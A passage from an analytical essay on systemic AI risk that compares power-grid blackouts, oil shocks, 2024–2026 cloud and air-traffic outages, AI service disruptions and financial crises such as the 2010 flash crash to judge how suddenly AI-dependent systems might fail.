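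The operators prevented this by cutting off customers. At the peak they cut about 20,000 MW, and they kept some cuts in place for more than 70 hours. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. State officials later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. The controlled cuts in Texas coincided with far more reported deaths than the total blackout in Iberia, where the weather was mild. How long people can manage without power depends heavily on other conditions, such as the weather.

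The head of the Texas grid said at the time that a complete blackout could have lasted for weeks or months. Nobody knows if he was right. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day of their blackout, but the Texan grid has only weak connections to its neighbours, and the cold that had stopped ordinary power stations might also have stopped the black-start stations needed to restart the grid. Mondaq's *FERC and NERC issue critical report on February 2021 freeze* notes that the federal inquiry recommended further study of this risk. Gas-fired stations also depend on wells and pipelines, many of which need electricity. This is the most serious real example of how a blackout might have turned into a collapse, and it depends on the same shock disabling both the grid and the means of restarting it.

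An AI company would have its own black-start problem if its engineers could no longer repair its systems without AI. The company could avoid this much as grid operators do, by keeping some tools that work when everything else is down and practising with them regularly.

### Oil shocks

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. World supply fell by around 7%. The official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January 1974.

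The 1973 oil embargo was sudden, but its effects came gradually because tankers already at sea kept arriving for weeks and refineries had stocks. American drivers queued for petrol, and the government lowered the speed limit to save fuel. Producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. By 1975 Americans were using about 6% less oil than in 1973, partly because of a long recession, though economists disagree about how much of the recession was due to oil. Over the following decade, power companies switched to other fuels and carmakers sold smaller cars. Industrial countries also founded the International Energy Agency, whose importing members must hold stocks equal to 90 days of imports.

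An oil shortage leaves some people with less oil or makes them pay more for it. Higher prices encourage people to cut their least important journeys. A grid can't adjust this way within a few seconds. Spain lost generation equal to about a tenth of its demand, and moments later all its customers lost power. In 1973 the world lost a similar share of its oil, but nearly all the remaining oil still reached users.

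The war that began on 28 February 2026 between Iran and the United States and Israel caused another such shock, and this one affected AI's supply chain. The war largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. The closure affected a third of the world's crude oil exports and a fifth of its natural gas exports, according to Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ ve savaş*, a Turkish summary of an article in *The Atlantic*. The price of oil rose by 40% in a month. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the advanced chips for AI, get much of their energy from the Gulf. Iran also attacked some data centres directly.

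Helium was the most immediate worry for chipmakers, who use it to detect leaks and keep production very clean. It has few substitutes. About a third of the world's supply came from Qatar, as a by-product of natural gas. South Korean chipmakers had been getting around 65% of theirs from Qatar, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Helium supply crisis hits semiconductor industry amid Hormuz blockade*. Helium is also hard to stockpile, because about 1% escapes from storage every day.

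A rough calculation shows how much the leakage matters. Suppose a chipmaker has enough helium for 75 days of normal use and loses 65% of its deliveries. Without leakage, the stock would last 75/0.65, or about 115 days. If 1% of the remaining helium also escaped each day, the stock would last about 77 days.

Analysts disagreed about how serious this was, partly because they were writing at different times. In late April, eight weeks into the war, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reported no immediate threat to chip production and forecast that the AI investment boom would continue. By June, however, Kara's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (2026) reported that East Asian factories had almost used up emergency stocks meant to last 60 to 90 days, and that helium stranded on ships was boiling off before it could reach them. Kara forecast that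 chipmakers would have to ration helium over the next three months and would give priority to their most profitable AI chips. In that case, makers of cheaper electronics would suffer before AI companies did.

Tom's Hardware's *The ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage* also lists shortages of aluminium and of the liquefied natural gas that some power stations burn to supply data centres. Higher energy and chip prices make data centres more expensive to build and run. But even by Kara's account, the industry had three months to find other suppliers, recycle more helium or decide who should go without.

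### Is AI more like a grid or more like oil?

People use "AI" to mean both a service delivered over a network in seconds and the chips and models behind it. This is one reason neither the blackout analogy nor the oil shock analogy fits well.

| Question | Grid | Oil | AI is closer to | Effect on the case for a sudden crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must supply match demand at every moment? | Yes | No | Oil | Weakens it |
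| Can people keep stocks? | Very few | Months' worth | The grid for the service, oil for chips | Strengthens it for outages, weakens it for chip shortages |
| Can people copy it? | No | No | Neither | Faster repair, but shared flaws |
| Do physical links carry failures across borders? | Yes | No | Neither | Weakens it for cascades, not for shared faults |
| Can users switch supplier? | Rarely | Usually, at a price | Oil | Weakens it unless many suppliers fail together |

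When demand on a grid exceeds supply, all the generators on it slow down together, so a shortage in one city affects equipment hundreds of miles away. An AI company with too many requests can make people wait, limit how much each person uses or give them a smaller model. Some customers get worse service or none, but the chips keep working for everyone else. The Texan operators had minutes to cut demand or risk losing the whole grid. An AI company that took an hour to react might have an hour of slow answers. Slow answers would still be a serious problem for a customer that needed them within a second, such as a grid operator using AI to balance supply and demand.

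AI services, like electricity, can hardly be stockpiled, because nobody can save an idle hour on a chip and use it later. A bank could score its existing customers overnight and rely on those scores if the model failed in the morning, but a chatbot can't answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Losing the supply of new chips would do damage more slowly, because a chip can work for years, whereas a tank of petrol can be burned only once. If factories stopped making chips tomorrow and 10% of the remaining ones wore out each year, 81% would still be running after two years. AI companies that had planned to grow would be in trouble long before that, but their customers would have plenty of time to adjust.

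An AI model can be copied, unlike a power station or a barrel of oil, so a company that loses a data centre can run the same model on chips elsewhere if it has enough to spare. If it has two equal data centres, each running at 80% of capacity, and one burns down, the other can handle only 62.5% of the total work. Copying doesn't help if one company controls every copy and switches them all off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Copying also makes common-mode failures harder to avoid, because every copy has the same flaws and so they can all fail at once.

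Connections between power grids both spread the Iberian blackout and helped to end it. A problem that began in southern Spain blacked out Portugal within half a minute. But the lines to France disconnected automatically, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The same lines then helped to restart Spain's grid. Data centres in different countries don't have to stay synchronised, so one can't bring down another in this way, but they can still fail together if a faulty update reaches all of them. Grid engineers have spent decades deciding where the grid should split in an emergency. AI companies can do something similar by updating one region at a time, though neither physics nor any international standard requires it.

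Most households can't switch to another grid, since even those that can choose their supplier get electricity over the same wires. A refinery can usually buy oil from another country if it pays enough. AI looks more like oil, because users can switch providers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters can open a different one in a minute, though a firm that has built a product around one model may need weeks to test a replacement. But the price mechanism that helped in 1973 is weaker for AI. Many users pay a fixed monthly fee, so in a shortage they have no financial reason to give up their least important requests, and a hospital may have to wait behind students unless it has paid for priority.

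Switching also works only if the remaining suppliers have enough spare chips. Oil importers keep emergency reserves because governments require them to. The equivalent for AI would be chips that a company would have to buy and leave idle while its competitors used theirs.

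## What failures of cloud, software and AI services have shown so far

AI companies deliver their models through the same kinds of data centres, networks and software updates as other online services. Failures of those services are therefore a closer guide to how AI might fail than blackouts or oil shocks. Online services have had several very large failures since 2024.

### One bad file, July 2024

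CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors a company's Windows computers for attacks. Shortly after 04:00 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent those computers a small file of new detection rules. CrowdStrike later said the rules needed 21 pieces of information, while the software on the computers supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing piece, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike checks such files before releasing them, but a bug in the checking program let this one through.

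The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Hospitals postponed operations, and some airlines wrote out boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, while most competitors recovered much sooner.

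The computers all crashed because of the same fault, a common-mode failure, so one correction was enough. CrowdStrike had it ready in little more than an hour, but most of the crashed computers couldn't download it. A technician usually had to restart each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work. About 97% of the affected machines were running again six days after the failure. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages.

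### A missing address, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, rents out computers and databases to other firms. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, customers in its northern Virginia region lost contact with a database service called DynamoDB. Computers find an online service by looking up its network address in a directory, the Domain Name System. Amazon runs several copies of a program that keeps Amazon's entries in that directory up to date. According to Amazon, one copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new entry with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old entry in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address. The program couldn't repair this, so engineers fixed it by hand.

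They restored the address within three hours, but the disruption lasted about 12 hours more. Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers used DynamoDB to keep track of its machines. When the database returned, this system tried to reconnect to all of them at once and became overloaded. Engineers had to limit requests and restart parts of it. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity had trouble that day, and most of their users had to wait for the services to recover.

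Nine days later, a failure at Microsoft's cloud service Azure disrupted logins for millions of people for over five hours. IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet* argues that organisations come to a halt when they can't verify who their staff are. It adds that an email failure can be harder to repair because people need email to recover their accounts and coordinate the work. Grid operators have the same difficulty when a power station needs electricity to start.

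### A day without email, November 2026

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 was a cascading failure that began in the gateway servers connecting users to their mailboxes. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that a change introduced in July contained the bug. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they ran on older machines with fewer processor cores and used a different pattern of traffic.

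According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary conditions then coincided. Engineers had taken some servers out of use for maintenance, traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. About 14% of capacity was offline, so each remaining server had to carry roughly 16% more than it would have with all servers running (1/0.86). Microsoft says the system would have coped without the bug. Because of the bug, overloaded servers froze, and the system automatically moved their traffic to other servers, which froze too. At worst, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that a separate mechanism for containing such failures didn't work.

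Engineers took three hours to work out that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and put it back.

The email service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries and an estimated loss of about $7 billion, or around $16 for each of Microsoft 365's 430 million users. Hundreds of British hospitals, GP practices and community services had trouble. Some staff went back to paper records, but hospitals still cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals.

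Email also has a buffer time, because a mail server that can't deliver a message keeps trying for a set period before giving up. El Cronista reports that Microsoft extended this period from 24 to 48 hours. Under the old limit, the first messages would have expired ten minutes after service returned, while engineers were still clearing the backlog. Microsoft found no permanent loss of business messages. It could lengthen the buffer by changing a setting, which isn't possible for a hospital's fuel or a shop's food.

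### The ground stop and the rest of the week

Air traffic control failed the next day, a little over four hours after Microsoft's email service came back. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the explanation that Bryan Bedford, head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new network device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and had trouble again, because the main fibre-optic line had a fault he didn't know about. He forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line and then across the network.

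Bohrer and D'Innocenzio report in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* that the network was receiving over 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Controllers had gaps in their radio contact and radar, so officials stopped all take-offs. Aircraft already in the air landed safely using established procedures for such a failure, but aviation had no fallback that would let airlines keep to their schedules.

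The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris blames two incompatible types of router and a recent change from copper to fibre. The week before L3Harris gave this explanation, the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise said the device involved wasn't a router and had worked as L3Harris configured it, with an unneeded feature switched on, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. The FAA's own analysis is still preliminary. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that only 69 of the upgraded routers were in operation and that the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600, so technicians will have to make similar changes thousands more times.

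The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, later said that SMART, an AI tool for managing air traffic, had played no role in the ground stop, and Bedford's account gives it none. There was an obvious reason to suspect it, because the FAA had extended SMART to the whole country three days earlier, as KPBS's *Flights halted at airports across US* (2026) reported on the afternoon of the ground stop.

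Several more failures followed, including one at the payroll company Workday, which was down from Friday evening into Saturday, and many workers couldn't clock in. The explanations in the table are the operators' own, as reported by Protos and the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’*.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Banking services, with slow transactions | An internal software bug |
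| 17 November | Apple | iCloud and the App Store | An unspecified internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | "Temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance |
| 17 November | National Weather Service | Its website, for about an hour | Routine network maintenance |

### Were the November failures connected?

Some people doubted that so many failures in one week were a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* quotes Senator Josh Hawley's doubts and the journalist John Herrman's view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

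Whether six failures in a week are surprising depends on how many there usually are. If large outages happened independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance that a year would have at least one calendar week with six or more would be about 3%. At two a week, it would be about 58%. There is no agreed list of what counts as a large outage, and reporters probably covered small failures that week which they would normally have ignored. So the number of failures alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

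The stated causes are better evidence, and they are all different. Microsoft has published a final report on its failure, and the FAA has published a preliminary explanation of its own. Neither account involves the other's systems, and based on what is public, no shared component caused both failures. These are the two best-documented cases, as the other operators have given much less detail.

Pressure to fix security flaws quickly may still have contributed to all of these failures. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations have to fix many at once, on systems that can't handle the pace of change. Anne Neuberger, a former NSA and White House official, similarly suspected that installing several fixes together had caused the NSA's outage, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected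 software vulnerabilities*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also attributed the week's failures to organisations patching and upgrading old systems.

The number of fixes has increased. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 newly listed flaws in Microsoft products that month. By July, the total for 2026 was already higher than for any full year in the previous two decades. Attackers have also become faster. Google warned in November that they were using AI to examine software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build attacks on anyone who hadn't yet installed the update.

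But the two best-documented failures don't fit Warner's explanation well. The FAA's contractor was replacing old equipment in a planned upgrade unrelated to any newly discovered flaw. Microsoft's bug arrived in July, the month of the record, but the company first traced it to an earlier capacity upgrade and has ruled out AI tools as a cause. Neuberger could be right about the NSA, but she was offering a suspicion. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told a news agency, according to Daily Sabah, that public information doesn't establish any direct AI involvement. He thinks the outages reveal more about adding new technology to ageing infrastructure.

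Warner's argument may matter more for the future. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also warned that AI could cause more outages by exposing flaws faster. After CrowdStrike's failure, companies learned to release updates gradually, but this leaves the last customers unprotected for longer. If attackers need only hours to exploit a published fix, companies will be under pressure to update every customer at once, and a faulty update would then reach all of them. AI could therefore make sudden failures more likely even in organisations that don't use it.

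Officials denied that any of the failures was an attack. Clayton ruled out both a cyberattack and coordinated action by a foreign state, and the homeland security secretary said he was 98% confident. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected that companies were denying an attack while admitting they didn't know the cause, which was a fair criticism at the time. Microsoft and the FAA have since published detailed accounts of accidents, but for Apple, JPMorgan and the NSA the public still has little more than their word. Nothing published so far supports the theory of an attack.

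Rogers also argued that even if every failure was an accident, if one technician's mistake can stop the country's take-offs, someone might find it easy to stop them deliberately. Hackers do attack physical equipment, and the month before they had spoiled food in French supermarkets by taking control of the refrigerators.

Some Americans responded by stocking up on food, water and batteries, and one maker of survival kits reported that its online sales rose roughly fivefold. These households can now manage for longer in a real emergency, but if everyone bought supplies in the same week, shops could run short even if the food system were working normally.

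### How often AI services fail

AI services fail much more often than the big cloud companies, though usually with less effect. Ookla, which runs the complaint site Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million reports from American users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It found that the leading AI platforms had 51 major disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). A day counted as major if a service received more than ten times its normal daily number of reports.

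Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude therefore had a major disruption on 43% of the days in the quarter. At least by this measure, the increase came mostly from one company that had trouble keeping up, so it is weak evidence about whether AI services in general are becoming less reliable.

The threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Suppose a service normally gets 100 reports a day, so a problem counts as a major disruption only if it brings more than 1,000. If the service then triples its users, an ordinary day brings about 300 reports, and a little over three times the usual number is enough to pass the threshold. Ookla could avoid this by updating its baseline as each service grows, but if it doesn't, a fast-growing service like Claude would look much worse.

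User reports have other limits. People complain more when an outage is in the news, and they may blame the chatbot for a fault in their own network or in a cloud service it runs on. An hour-long outage can register much the same as a day-long one if enough people complain. Above all, complaints don't show whether users lost something trivial or a day's work.

Still, the number of complaints can give a rough idea of how many people notice an outage. Singh reports that Downdetector received more than 7.4 million reports during Microsoft's outage in November, about twice the total in Ookla's data for four AI services and two cloud companies over more than 15 months. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Ookla counted only American users, while Microsoft's outage was worldwide. But it suggests that far more people notice at once when email fails than when a chatbot does.

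TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, an opinion piece by an executive at a company that sells resilience software, cites an analysis of nearly 178,000 public incidents. AI-related incidents made up more than a tenth of reported outages, about six times the rate in 2023. "AI-related" could mean that AI caused the outage or that an AI service went down. Some increase was also inevitable, since there were far fewer AI products to fail in 2023.

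### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 for about 18 days. Customers couldn't expect engineers to fix the problem overnight, as they might in an outage, so anyone who needed the model had to find a substitute. Most could use Anthropic's older models, which were still available, so Fable 5 was substitutable in Shelby's terms.

The episode was an unusually easy test because the model's predecessor was probably almost as good for most purposes. Anthropic also switched its users over itself, so the episode is better evidence that Anthropic could redirect them than that they could have left Anthropic. The people who lost most were presumably those whose work needed abilities that only the new model had, and there can't have been many of them three days after its release.

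An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have been much harder to cope with. Customers would have had to rewrite their instructions, test another company's model on their own work and compete for its chips with everyone else who had just lost Claude. Some firms already keep a second supplier connected for this reason, but the US government might have restricted that supplier too, since it could issue similar orders to OpenAI or Google.

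### Resilience or shallow dependence?

These failures were often sudden, and some affected much of the world, but services came back within hours or days. That could mean modern economies recover well from such shocks, or that they don't yet depend heavily on the systems that failed.

Failures of ordinary software have shown both resilience and fairly deep dependence. During Microsoft's outage, some hospitals cancelled operations and could do only part of their work with paper records. CrowdStrike's failure allows a comparison between companies because the same file hit many airlines on the same morning. Delta needed five days to recover while others needed one or two, so much of the damage depended on how well each company could recover.

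Shallow dependence is the better explanation so far for the limited harm from AI outages. Claude had 39 days of major disruption in one quarter in early 2026, which led mainly to complaints. If vital functions had relied on Claude alone, the disruption should have caused serious and visible harm. By Manheim's reasoning, dependence could deepen if AI services became more reliable, because customers would have less reason to keep a fallback.

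Repair was also easier because most other things still worked. Amazon's engineers had electricity and telephones, and Microsoft's could travel to work. The email outage and the ground stop might have complicated each other if they had overlapped, but about four hours separated them. None of these cases shows what would happen if a failure took away the tools or people that engineers needed to repair it.

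Seven failures are also too few to rule out a much longer one. If a third of all large failures lasted more than a month, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing seven in a row that all ended within a month.

At least one serious failure has lasted for weeks. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected the systems and had to rebuild many of them before anyone could trust them again. Hospitals and pharmacies submitted claims by hand or through Change's competitors, but many stopped receiving payments. UnitedHealth lent them billions of dollars so they could keep paying their staff.

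## Finance and the wider economy

Finance is an obvious place to look for a sudden crisis involving AI, because people can lose a great deal of money in an afternoon without any machine breaking. Automated traders and lenders could all pull back at once, investors could lose confidence in the companies building AI, or AI could replace so many workers that households can no longer afford what firms produce. Commentators often treat these as the same risk, although only the first requires automated systems to behave badly, and the third would happen because AI worked extremely well.

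### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and then recovered most of the loss. This became known as the "flash crash", a name military analysts later adapted to coin "flash war". *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, gives the official explanation.

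Traders were already nervous about European government debt that day, and buyers were scarce. Then a fund company set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that the markets "went into shock". FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the most intense minutes.

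| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts to sell contracts worth over $4 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, start selling too. The futures fall by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
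| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price steadies |
| 2:45–3:00 | Buyers disappear for many individual shares, then return |

The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts but didn't want to keep them, so they resold them, often to one another, and every resale added to the volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the traders then passed contracts around until the volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no more people wanted to own them. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts when it took account of price and time.

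Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms that normally offered to buy shares had set their systems to pause when prices moved strangely. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but it left sellers with almost no buyers. Some orders went through at "stub quotes", placeholder offers that nobody expected to use, and a few shares in large companies sold for a penny.

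The crash reversed quickly because nothing had happened to the companies. Their shares had become cheap, so people had an obvious reason to buy once they trusted the prices. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with letting buyers return. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. American authorities later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with fake orders. Economists who re-examined the data found that it was consistent with the official explanation, and they did not conclude that Sarao had caused the crash.

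The exchange's pause helped because it stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' own pauses had done so much harm because firms dropped out one by one and left the remaining sellers with fewer buyers.

American exchanges now pause trading in a share that moves too far within a few minutes, and halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. A halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, but it can't make them want to buy. The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and shares kept falling because the pandemic was a real reason to sell. They reached their lowest point on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary. Halts can also encourage traders to sell early, before a halt stops them from trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week.

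The flash crash was a joint failure that happened faster than people could respond, so it supports the second and third premises of the case for sudden collapse. It doesn't support the fourth or fifth, since nobody went without food or power and the market recovered within the hour. It also didn't involve anything that people would now call AI, since the program followed a simple rule. But the market did depend on automated dealers, because human dealers could not take over in time when the automated ones stopped quoting prices.

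### Would AI make a financial crisis faster?

Regulators worry that financial firms will rely on the same AI suppliers and that their AI systems will react in the same way. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, examined how far firms rely on a few critical suppliers and how easily they could replace them. Its researchers had already listed correlated markets, cyberattacks and poorly governed models as other weaknesses. In November 2026 the Bank of England drew on outages at Microsoft and Google to advise financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

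The Bank's other concern is AI agents that trade or make payments. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee concluded that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned in June that agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and might need new rules (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). By November the committee was examining what would happen if many agents responded to similar information or interacted across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

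In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thought AI could help investors manage risk and make markets more efficient in ordinary times, but also make markets faster and more volatile under stress. It found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, compared with less than once a year for other actively managed funds. This suggests that AI funds could all sell quickly, but not that they would sell at the same time.

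Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI could shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. In a crisis, a bank can carry on as usual or run, which means protecting itself by selling assets and hoarding cash. In a simple example, running always costs a bank 2, while carrying on costs nothing if the other banks stay calm and 10 if they run. The bank should run as soon as it thinks the chance that the others will run is above 20%, so a little bad news can reverse its decision. Banks whose AI systems analyze the same data in similar ways would reach that threshold at about the same time, and each would know that the slowest bank loses most. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to make markets calmer most of the time, so a long quiet period would be poor evidence of safety.

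Their argument is theoretical, but crises have become faster even without AI agents. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 that agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A bank can already fail in two days, so the larger change might be that agents would move the money of people who now pay no attention to their bank's health. Deposit insurance would still remove much of the reason to run, but most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the insured limit.

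Experiments with language models give the herding argument mixed support. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, repeated a classic experiment with models in place of people. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done, and decided whether to trade. People in such experiments often ignore their hint and follow the crowd, but the models relied mainly on their hints and herded less. When Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit, however, the models also learned from the crowd and herded when it was profitable.

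In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning, Camerer and colleagues tested language models in a trading game known for producing bubbles among human players. The models mostly kept the price close to the asset's true value, and their strategies varied less than people's did. This similarity was harmless in the game, where the rules told every player how to work out the true value. In a real crisis nobody knows the true value, so having many traders with similar strategies would be more dangerous.

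Neither experiment included debt, which can force even calm and well-informed traders to sell. In September 2022, British government bonds fell sharply after the government announced unfunded tax cuts. Pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds needed cash at once, so they sold bonds, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales. The Bank of England began buying bonds five days after the announcement and stopped the spiral with about £19 billion of purchases. If AI had sped up the selling so that it took an afternoon instead of five days, the Bank might have acted too late.

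Danielsson and Uthemann therefore recommend that central banks agree in advance on lending that starts automatically when market stress reaches a certain level. They also want regulators to have their own AI systems that can query those of private firms. The Bank of England is simulating herding (Insurance Journal, 2026) and has considered "kill switches" for AI traders (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). A kill switch could stop a single faulty trader, but if many firms used theirs at once, they could also remove the buyers, much as the firms' own pauses did in 2010.

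Automated lending would probably go wrong more slowly, because borrowers take months to fall behind. The failure would be sudden if many lenders' models changed in the same way and led them to withdraw credit from the same firms. Central banks can lend to banks within hours, but they can't easily make those banks lend to a particular shop or farm.

People can do without a working stock market for a while, but they need to pay for things every day. A bank's outage, such as JPMorgan's in November 2026, can delay payments without any financial crisis. A much longer interruption came in 1970, when a dispute closed most Irish banks for over six months. The economy kept going as people wrote one another cheques that nobody could cash, and shopkeepers and publicans, who knew their customers, judged whose to accept. Few customers now carry a chequebook or buy from someone who knows them, so this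 fallback would be harder to improvise.

### A fall in AI investment

An AI investment crash would start with falling expectations of profit. Companies are building data centres faster than they can pay for them out of current income, and the Bank of England estimates that the largest operators, or hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, and the commitments include leases and guarantees, which are hard for outsiders to assess.

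Some chipmakers also help finance their own customers. Wray's *Artificial Intelligence* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026) describes how Nvidia has accepted shares in OpenAI to finance OpenAI's chip purchases. Nvidia's rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy a tenth of AMD at a penny a share. If OpenAI's prospects worsened, its suppliers could lose both a customer and the value of their investment. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) adds that Nvidia has guaranteed other companies' obligations, and that some private credit funds have become more selective about data-centre deals.

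In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated that a fall in share prices as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households over $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's national output, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She estimated that this would reduce growth in American consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points and economic growth by about two. Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so her figures imply that households would cut their spending by only three or four cents for every dollar of wealth they lost. Losing two points of growth would cause a recession in most years, but it would be far short of a collapse.

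Debt could make a crash worse. The dot-com crash of 2000–2002 ruined shareholders, and the American recession of 2001 lasted eight months. The crash of 2008 also ruined banks, and that recession lasted 18 months. Wray argues that AI financing looks more like the financing before 2008, because lenders are again repackaging risky loans for pension funds and moving debt into separate companies. He cites Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres. In late 2025 the annual price of five-year insurance on its debt tripled to as much as 1.11% of the sum insured. If lenders could recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implied only a roughly 9% chance of default over the five years. Wray also concedes that several of the biggest spenders have large incomes from other businesses, unlike the failed dot-com companies.

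Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November 2026, though they soon recovered some of it, according to 世界新聞網's Chinese-language report *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that the effects on other markets had been limited and that the British financial system had coped. This is good evidence that not every sharp fall in AI shares would bring down the banks, but it is weaker evidence about a larger fall, because investors with heavier losses might have to sell government bonds and other assets to repay their loans. The Financial Stability Board (2026) is particularly concerned that several shocks could arrive together, and a fall in AI shares could easily coincide with trouble over energy prices or government debt.

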